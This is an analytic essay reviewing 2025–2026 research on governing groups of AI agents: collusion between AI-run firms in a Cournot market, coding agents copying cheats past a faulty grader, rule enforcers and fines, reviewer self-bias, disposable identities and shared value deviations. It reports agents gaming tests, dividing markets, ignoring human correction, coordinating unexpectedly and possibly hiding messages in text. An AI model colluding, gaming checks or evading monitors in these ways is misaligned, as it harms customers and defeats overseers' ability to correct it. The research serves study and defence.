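Separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats in these experiments too, but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the weak grader. A misleading "pass" can therefore sway reviewers as well as workers, so reviewers should probably judge the code before they see its score.

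### How two firms divide a market

In these coding experiments, a single agent usually committed the violation, whereas the harm in collusion comes from what several agents do together. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied collusion using Cournot competition, a model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two firms can each make products A and B for $40 a unit, and each product sells for $100 minus $1 for each unit on the market. If each firm maximizes its profit given the other's output, both make 20 units of each product, the price is $60, and each firm earns $800 a round. If one firm makes only A and the other only B, each makes 30 units and earns $900, while customers get 30 units of each product instead of 40 and pay $70 a unit. Either firm could earn an extra $225 in a single round by making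 15 units of the other's product, so the arrangement lasts only while each expects the other to retaliate.

In the experiment, an AI model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but they saw recent output, prices and profits, and each kept notes on its own strategy. The researchers paired three models with copies of themselves and with one another, and ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each set of rules.

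The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. A firm with lower costs for one product will specialise somewhat even without collusion, so they counted only the excess over what independent competition would produce. They scored each run from 0 to 4, where 4 means severe collusion, such as specialisation more than 150% above the competitive level.

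| Rules | Runs | Severe collusion | Average on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 90 | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Public rulebook with an outside enforcer | 90 | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written prohibition was a notice in each firm's instructions that banned collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that decisions might be monitored. It did not reliably reduce collusion. Collusion fell somewhat between two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose between two copies of GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60 on the scale. The enforcer reduced collusion in all six pairings.

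Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of identical models. Mixing models this way may reduce shared mistakes, but both models in each pair still stood to gain from higher prices.

### How the enforcer works

The enforcer consists of two ordinary programs, neither of which uses an AI model. One checks the public market data for four warning signs: firms changing output together, their outputs staying unusually close, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising. The other applies penalties from a published list. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is suspension from the market for several rounds. A firm that behaves well for two rounds earns a credit that reduces a later penalty.

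Each round, every firm reads a notice listing its status, its penalties, how to recover, and its rival's status. The programs also keep a log that nobody can rewrite, so an outsider can check each penalty against the rulebook.

Across the 90 runs, the enforcer issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions. It rejected 244 other requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted long enough. Only nine runs had no enforcement, so publishing the rules alone was rarely enough.

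The comparison with the written prohibition does not fully isolate the effect of the penalties, because the enforcer's notices contained both a threat and an instruction to "diversify across commodities". That instruction is close to telling firms how to score well on the collusion scale. Testing a further group with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

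The scale also misses collusion in which the firms split both products evenly. In the example above, each firm could make 15 units of each product. The price would still be $70 and each firm would still earn $900, but the scale would record no collusion because neither firm would specialise or dominate. The enforcer might still notice that the two outputs were unusually close. Total profits fell by 16% under the enforcer, which suggests that competition did increase, although the fines may account for part of the fall.

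### When the enforcer is wrong

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms low and accepted that the enforcer would miss some early collusion. They do not report the false alarm rate, and even a low rate can make a false alarm likely over many rounds. If an enforcer wrongly flags an honest firm in 2% of rounds, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging that firm at least once in 50 rounds (1 − 0.98^50).

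A firm that specialises because it has found a cheaper way to make one product may look the same in the market data as a colluding firm. It can regain its standing by changing what it produces, but the published list includes no step for disputing the finding. An honest firm could therefore lose all its profit for a round and then give up an efficient strategy to avoid another fine. An outside appeal would help if whoever heard it could look at evidence beyond the signals that triggered the penalty.

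A fixed program at least gains nothing from its verdicts and can't be persuaded to change them. But a firm that learns the program's thresholds can stay just inside them, much as auditors in Gujarat reported pollution just below the legal limit. An AI model acting as the enforcer could read a firm's notes and consider its reasons. If it were a copy of the model running the firms, however, it might also judge market division to be a sensible business strategy.

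Vaid's reviewer shows that a copy can enforce a clear rule about code, but nobody has run the equivalent test in the Cournot market. Researchers could test a copy of the firms' model, a model from another company and the existing program as the detector. They could plant cases of both honest specialisation and real collusion, then count how often each detector flags the honest cases and how often it misses the collusion.

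### Other rules for the same agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested an adapted version of this enforcer in a different market, where it helped much less. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The researchers tried eight sets of rules for 200 rounds each and added agents programmed to cheat after rounds 50, 100 and 150. The table gives the average benefit to an honest agent over the whole run.

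| Rules added to free communication | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides agree | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 1,352 |
| Outside enforcer with warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints court with a filing fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

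Ng and Shen conclude that preventing a violation works better than punishing it afterwards. The neutral program, which they call mediation, makes cheating impossible in any trade that both sides hand over to it, and honest agents lose nothing by using it. This is the best-supported of their results. However, they ran each set of rules only once, so chance could easily explain the smaller differences between sets of rules.

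Their explanation for the two worst results is less convincing. They suggest that agents left the punishing to others and that the filing fee discouraged complaints. But if agents had ignored these options, they should have done about as well as with no added rules. The complaints court and paid punishment were already well behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived, so either the options themselves disrupted trade or those two runs were unlucky.

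*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that punishment between agents can backfire. Four agents played a game in which each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor lost 0.6 on balance. In the human study on which the game was based, players could pay to punish one another, and this sustained contributions. Among the agents, the paper reports, punishment slightly reduced contributions, partly because agents who gave more were punished more.

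Even a well-aimed fine can increase violations if it is too small. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy office supplies under a rule that required certified vendors, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time when the instructions gave no penalty. It obeyed only 34% of the time when the instructions added that a violation risked a $2,400 fine but that an audit was unlikely. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it obeyed every time again. The small fine apparently acted as a price for breaking the rule, as happened at a group of daycare centres where parents came late more often once they were charged for it. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time with or without the small fine.

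News of someone else's punishment had a much better effect in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment than in Vaid's. When fines were low, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Vaid's agents read that the cheat's author had been penalised, and most still cheated. Okamoto and colleagues tested single agents that could already see an easy way to comply, whereas Vaid's agents faced a test they could pass only by cheating.

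Agents that can write their own rules don't necessarily adopt good ones. *GovSim* is a simulation in which agents share a fishery and must limit their catch to preserve it. Most groups fail, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). In a newer version, five agents could also propose rules, written as short programs, and vote on them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that the agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then rejected those rules in the vote.

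### Testing models together with their institutions

The same rule can also have opposite effects on different models. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) kept the agents and the task fixed and changed only one rule. Three agents with unequal resources had to contribute enough together to reach a target. If they fell short, the rule determined who was eliminated from the game. Over 33,924 games with seven models, changing the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

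Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents, but the worst for four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of 228 starting positions.

In one-round games, GPT-5.1 agents let the poorest player be eliminated 81% of the time when a sentence in the instructions said that player was at risk. When Chen deleted the sentence and left the payoffs unchanged, the rate fell to 22%. Over three rounds without the sentence, it rose back to 65%, because the agents worked out the rule from who was eliminated.

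These results support a wider argument that researchers should test models together with the rules they will work under. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* calls this combination the "model-in-institution" and argues for testing it because agents that behave well individually can still produce a harmful result together. It also warns against judging an institution by how much it punishes. Sanctions must be proportionate and reversible, and members must be able to understand them and regard them as legitimate.

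Agents can also be sanctioned without fines, which work only if an agent is trying to make money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists alternatives such as cutting off an agent's communication, removing its access to tools or shared memory, and excluding it from the network. These limit what an agent can do even if they don't change what it wants.

These experiments can show that a rule changes behaviour, because the researchers change only the rule. They can also expose a weakness that tests of single agents miss. Vaid's main model rarely cheated alone, so it would have passed a single-agent test.

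These experiments don't measure how often agents in real use break rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave agents a faulty test every time, while most real tests are presumably sound. Ng and Shen told their agents to care only about their own benefit. Deployed agents also work for longer, on more varied tasks and often with people watching, which could make violations rarer or harder to see. Unplanned coordination does happen outside such experiments. OpenAI reports that its agents were unexpectedly communicating with one another in May 2026, two months before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

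An operator can learn more by experimenting on its own system. It could plant a harmless, recognisable cheat in the shared records of some teams, count how many agents copy it and how many report it, and measure how long it stays there. It could also assign different rules to different teams at random, as researchers did with the factories in Gujarat, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model.

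## Which features carry over to AI agents and which depend on people

Any group that works towards a goal has to divide up the work, pass on information and settle disagreements, whether its members are people or AI agents. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, finds that nearly all the failures in a catalogue drawn from 1,642 recorded runs of AI groups fit the standard problems of human organisations. It argues that the problems are universal, but that researchers still have to discover which solutions suit agents.

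The table compares seven features of human institutions.

| Feature | What it does | Human fact behind it | Evidence from AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent incentives | Remove the checker's reason to please whoever it checks | Checkers want pay and future work | A critic rewarded for winning invented flaws, while one rewarded for accuracy became accurate | Needs a substitute: training rewards that the checked party doesn't control |
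| Outside appeal | Lets a separate body reverse a wrong decision | Judges think differently, and losers often know they were wronged | No direct evidence | Untested |
| Divided authority | Stops any one party completing a harmful action | Officials have rival ambitions | A fixed gate and a sandbox stopped most disguised attacks | Carries over where software enforces it |
| Public records | Let outsiders find errors and trace their causes | Some readers have a reason to look, and people fear exposure | Agents copied cheats from a shared record | Carries over if workers can't see rejected work |
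| Paid criticism | Gives people a reason to look for faults | A report takes effort to write | Poor reports, many of them AI-written, swamped curl | Needs a substitute: pay only for faults that a program can confirm |
| Sanctions | Make violations cost more than they gain | People fear loss and can't easily change identity | Fines and warnings cut collusion in one market, but a small fine made one model break a rule more often | Needs a substitute: penalties for the owner and limits on the agent |
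| Reversible decisions | Limit the harm from a mistake | Undoing work takes less effort than doing it | After an audit reversed its approval, 68% of agents still copied a cheat | Carries over for files, less well for what agents have already read |

The features that software can enforce without anyone's cooperation carry over best. The others depend on facts about people that the designers of human institutions could take for granted.

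### Separate minds

In science, courts and Wikipedia, people check one another's reasoning. To explain why this works, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argued in *Why do humans reason?* that people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. People therefore look for arguments that support what they already believe. This bias hinders someone thinking alone, but it does less harm in a group whose members disagree, because each side makes its own case and examines the other's.

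If they are right, people should judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by tricking people into judging their own arguments. In the first experiment, 237 people answered five logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told each person that they had originally given a different answer, and presented the person's real answer and argument as someone else's.

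About 47% of the participants did not notice that an argument presented as a stranger's was their own. Of these, 56% rejected the argument, which they had written a few minutes earlier. In a second experiment, 58% did. Some may have stuck with the answer they believed was theirs. But they rejected 66% of their bad arguments and only 41% of their good ones, so many could tell good arguments from bad ones once they thought the arguments came from a stranger.

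Language models show a similar asymmetry. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In the simplest cases the error was as obvious as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui defined a model's blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is its own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

Across 14 open models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, which means a model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors would recover from only about 28% of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, and reasoning models train on many more examples of self-correction.

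*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as monitors of code and of actions on a computer, and found the same leniency. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they reviewed it right after writing it as when they saw it in a fresh conversation. In another, models rated a working piece of code above a faulty one about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, compared with 89% when they rated the code in the same response that produced it. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias did not depend on being told who the author was.

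This asymmetry is much easier to deal with than the human one, because an operator can send the work to a new copy of the agent that has no memory of producing it, whereas a person can't choose to forget having written an argument.

But a new copy of the same model isn't an independent checker. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and failed to correct, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work, and the models caught only 4% to 11%. The models could recognise the errors Tsui had planted, whereas many of their natural errors probably reflected gaps in their knowledge.

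Models may also favour their own answers without recognising them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of this bias often confused it with accurate judgement, because a better model is right to prefer its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing a model's ranking of its own medical answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

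By contrast, self-preference disappeared under blind judging in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten models judged sets of story requirements chosen from a common list, so there was no prose style to recognise. When the sets were labelled, the judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whoever had made them. Hiding the model's name may have helped so little with medical answers because they contain the model's beliefs about medicine as well as its style.

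An operator should use a fresh copy of the agent as a reviewer and hide who wrote the work, but neither measure creates the disagreement that Mercier and Sperber thought essential. Agents can also be less critical of a teammate than of themselves. When Vaid showed agents a cheat that had been accepted, 84 of 84 copied it if it appeared to be a teammate's, compared with 72 of 84 if the same cheat appeared to be their own earlier attempt.

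### One lasting identity per person

A doctor who loses their licence can't come back as someone else, but an AI agent can. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a paper on how well regulators' anti-cartel methods would work on AI agents, gives the example of a developer who changes 1% of a penalised "Model A" and releases it as "Model A.1". There is no agreement on how much a model must change before it counts as a new one.

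A ban therefore deters an operator only as much as the cost of replacing the banned account. If an agent earns $500 a week and a new account costs $5, a permanent ban costs the operator about $5.

When identities are easy to create, one party can also pose as many. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent that registers four identities, which vouch for one another until a reputation system trusts them all. Its proposed remedies include allowing each person only one basic credential and tying every agent's identity to whoever is responsible for it.

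Both remedies rely on the owner's lasting identity instead of the agent's. In her talk *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) said that tracing every agent to a responsible person would require registration and identification systems that did not seem to exist yet. The alternative is to give agents legal personhood, as companies have, which wouldn't imply that they have feelings or moral rights. Someone cheated by an agent could then sue it without finding its owner. But a court could seize only what the agent owns, and the owner could keep the agent's account almost empty, so the law would also have to require a deposit.

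Even when every agent can be identified, it can be hard to tell which are to blame. Investigators of human cartels look for evidence in emails and minutes of meetings. Two pricing agents may raise their prices together because they agreed to, because each learned from the other's prices, or because they are copies that respond to the market in the same way. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* calls the difficulty of tracing a joint result to particular agents or training choices the attribution problem. An institution that penalised agents for behaving alike would often punish honest copies, as with AgentCity's search for voting blocs. It could also miss the cause of the behaviour. Many of the coding agents in Vaid's networks probably cheated because they all faced the same faulty test, and penalising them would not have fixed it.

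### Careers, reputations and fear of punishment

Reputation motivates people because they have careers to protect, and it helps others decide whom to trust. The second function carries over to AI agents even if they have no interest in their future, because an operator can still give difficult work only to agents with good records. This works as long as each agent still runs on the model that produced its record.

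Penalties have their clearest effect during training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to collude. The researchers then penalized any program that charged more than the market average, which changed what the programs learned. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew.

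A fine normally reaches a language model in use as a sentence in its instructions, without changing the model itself. Models differ widely in how they respond to such sentences, as they did in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment.

Regulators also break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses, which makes each member worry that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Agents with rival owners might face the same pressure to confess first, but copies of an agent that work for one owner have no separate losses to fear. Agents that have drifted into matching each other's prices may never have made a plan that they could confess.

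Rewarding informers is risky because two agents could collude and take turns reporting each other. If a report earns one agent $100 and costs the other $60, the pair gains $40 from every scheme it invents. To prevent this, the reward has to be smaller than the total penalties that result from the report.

### The effort that work used to cost

Writing a complaint, review or appeal takes a person time, so most people do it only when they think they have a case. Agents remove this filter, as curl's maintainers found. Deposits and automatic tests can partly replace it.

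Limited time also forces people to prioritize. A referee with one free afternoon will usually concentrate on the flaw that could invalidate the paper. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed to prioritize in this way. An operator could set a similar limit for AI reviewers by allowing each one only three objections and rewarding it according to how serious they turned out to be. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would help.

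### Disapproval and conscience

Most people follow most rules when nobody is checking. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who built the market enforcer, explain in a companion paper led by Pierucci (2026) why they don't expect this of agents. They use a grammar of institutions by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in which "Coding agents must not alter the tests" is a norm because it states a duty but no consequence. Adding "or they lose access to the project for a day" makes it a rule.

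Human institutions can rely heavily on norms because people respond to moral commitment, emotion and concern for their reputation. AI systems may lack reliable equivalents, so Pierucci and colleagues want compliance to depend entirely on explicit rules and penalties. In their model, an agent complies when the penalty is larger than the most it could gain by deviating. As with AgentCity's deposits, the penalty has to be even larger if monitors miss some violations.

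Pierucci and colleagues also argue that rules scale better than inspecting agents. Two agents that are safe alone may cause harm together, and a group of 10,000 contains almost 50 million pairs to check. A rulebook needs checking only once, however many agents it governs, although someone still has to monitor each agent. This is a good argument that rules take less work to check, but it assumes that the rulebook covers every way agents could gain by causing harm. A larger or more capable group will probably find ways that the rulebook's writers missed.

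The evidence doesn't support relying on penalties alone. Vaid's experiments had no penalty for cheating, and Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. On that task, at least, dispositions instilled by training achieved what Pierucci and colleagues rely on sanctions to achieve. They would reply that such dispositions can fail under pressure, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. To investigate this, Gradient Institute suggests telling agents that nobody is monitoring them and seeing whether their behaviour changes, though the agents may not believe it.

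Agents also respond to a teammate's objection, but possibly for a different reason than people do. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated when nobody commented on a teammate's cheat. The number was 53 when the cheater endorsed the cheat in the team's chat, and 18 when an honest agent instead posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule.

A teammate's warning may have reduced cheating mostly through the information it gave, rather than through peer pressure. Once a cheat had been labelled as accepted, a warning lowered cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna from about 96% to 82%. A neutral note admitting that the test was faulty lowered it by about the same amount, from 95% to 81%. These figures come from separate experiments, so they are only weak evidence that the warning's content mattered more than who disapproved. Placement also mattered, as an honest agent's explanation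 for giving up had little effect when it appeared in the shared record instead of the chat. With the explanation there, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without it.

Hadfield thinks a list of rules will never be enough. Human groups depend on shared judgments about what is acceptable, and those judgments keep changing. Courts, for example, have to interpret a constitution to decide what "due process" requires in a new case. Agents therefore need what Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to work out what a community currently accepts, partly by watching what it punishes.

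One of Hadfield's examples is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker paid per box walks around the vase, because the worker imagines what the employer, a court or the neighbours would think. Penalties alone wouldn't solve the robot's problem, because nobody had written a rule about vases.

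The two views are partly compatible. Explicit penalties suit violations that someone can list in advance, and the rest require shared judgment. But Vaid's results show a danger in learning norms by observation, since most agents followed the record of accepted work instead of the written ban. A newcomer to a corrupt police station might learn the local norms in the same way. Agents have to know whose judgment counts, so the people responsible for them must be able to overrule what the group accepts.

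### What agents make easier

Software can restrict what an agent sees without relying on the agent to obey instructions, as it did for the Critic in Waites's system. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests going further by showing each agent only part of the information and regularly changing the names agents see for one another, so that they can't form lasting partnerships. The platform can keep its own record of each agent's identity, so hiding identities from other agents needn't weaken penalties.

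An operator can also log every message, action and change to shared memory, which is a more complete record than investigators of human institutions can get. But language models can hide messages inside ordinary text, and even a complete log is more reliable evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it.

Rerunning an incident can help explain why it happened. If agents raised their prices together, for example, investigators could replay the incident with communication between the agents cut off. If the agents still raise their prices together, they didn't need messages to do so. Researchers can also run the same agents under different rulebooks, as suggested by both Törnberg and Pierucci et al.

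Because chance affects the results, researchers need almost 400 runs under each rulebook to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rule cuts the share of runs with a violation from 50% to 40%. No country could try out a constitution that many times. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in every run than it would in real use.

### When every member shares the deviation

Most error-correcting institutions depend on someone disagreeing. A reviewer objects, a losing party appeals, or one branch of government vetoes another's decision. If the values of every agent in a group deviate in the same way, no agent in the group has a reason to object.

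Suppose a hospital uses a group of agents to schedule appointments and tells them to put the sickest patients first. Because shorter queues scored well in training, the agents all favour patients who will be quick to treat. A fact-checking agent finds that every medical record is accurate, and a rule-checking agent finds that nobody has waited longer than the legal limit. A reviewing agent approves each schedule because it would have written the same one. If a patient appeals, another copy of the agent gives the same answer. The log is complete, but nobody reading it has identified a violation, so the penalties never apply.

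A factual error that everyone shares is easier to discover, because events may expose it, as when a bridge sags or an experiment fails. Reviewers can check a possible breach of a rule against the rule's text. In the hospital, the sick patients who wait too long are the most likely to suspect something, but they can't see anyone else's case.

Human institutions have the same weakness. In 1850 a Missouri jury freed Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had lived on free soil. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1852, and in 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. The appeals worked as designed and made the result worse, because most of the judges shared values. It took a civil war and a constitutional amendment to overturn the ruling. On a smaller scale, Trouche and colleagues note that people examine an argument only superficially when they agree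 with its conclusion.

An AI collective has people outside it who set its goals and can compare its conduct with those goals. If all its members deviate from the goals in the same way, and this affects many of their decisions, a small random sample of decisions should show it.

Recognising it is harder, because each schedule may look reasonable on its own. Reviewers would need totals, such as the average wait at each level of illness, and test cases where doctors had already agreed on the right order. They could also run the agents twice on the same patient, changing only the expected length of the appointment. If the patient's place in the queue changes, the agents are taking appointment length into account without having been told to. These tests find only deviations that reviewers think to look for.

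Adding a model from another company might help, but it is unclear how much. The main surveys of correlated errors used questions with known answers. A similar survey of values would need many cases where people already agree on what an agent should do.

### Who sets the standard and hears the appeal

Which features carry over depends partly on who runs the agents. Gradient Institute distinguishes three situations. An organisation that runs every agent in a group can set the standard, inspect the agents and stop them. Organisations whose agents share an environment can agree on common standards and a way to settle disputes, much as countries do for international flights. In an open environment nobody has authority over every agent, and an organisation can only restrict its own agents or limit their dealings to agents that meet a voluntary standard.

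Even a single organisation has a conflict of interest. The hospital sets its agents' goals, but it may benefit if the queue gets shorter for the wrong reason. Patients therefore need to be able to appeal to a body the hospital doesn't control, such as a regulator or a court.

Hadfield also proposes using juries of ordinary citizens to judge whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable. Twelve people couldn't review every appointment, but when copies of an agent share a deviation, thousands of cases involve the same question, so one ruling could settle them all. The operator could apply the ruling to every copy at once. A mistaken ruling would spread just as quickly, which is a reason to try each ruling on a few agents first.

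Hadfield thinks agents should certainly follow human institutions, but that people still have to decide whether agents should ever help run them by voting or serving as judges and jurors. An audience member at the talk said that institutions stay tied to people's wishes partly because they need people to carry out their decisions, and worried that if agents did that work, an institution could drift a long way before anyone could resist. Hadfield agreed that artificial entities can change institutions for the worse, and gave the example of companies whose legal rights let them influence politicians.

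An outside body needs both a good standard and the power to stop the agents. In an experiment that Gradient Institute describes, one agent invented a contact list and another created an empty file whose name suggested it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that someone had recently corrupted the file, and they put all their effort into recovering the list, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

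The operator shouldn't choose the members of the outside body or decide which cases reach it. Affected people, auditors and individual agents should all be able to bring cases, since a single agent may be the only member of its group that disagrees. An honest report like those in Vaid's experiments is useful only if it reaches a person who can change the faulty test.
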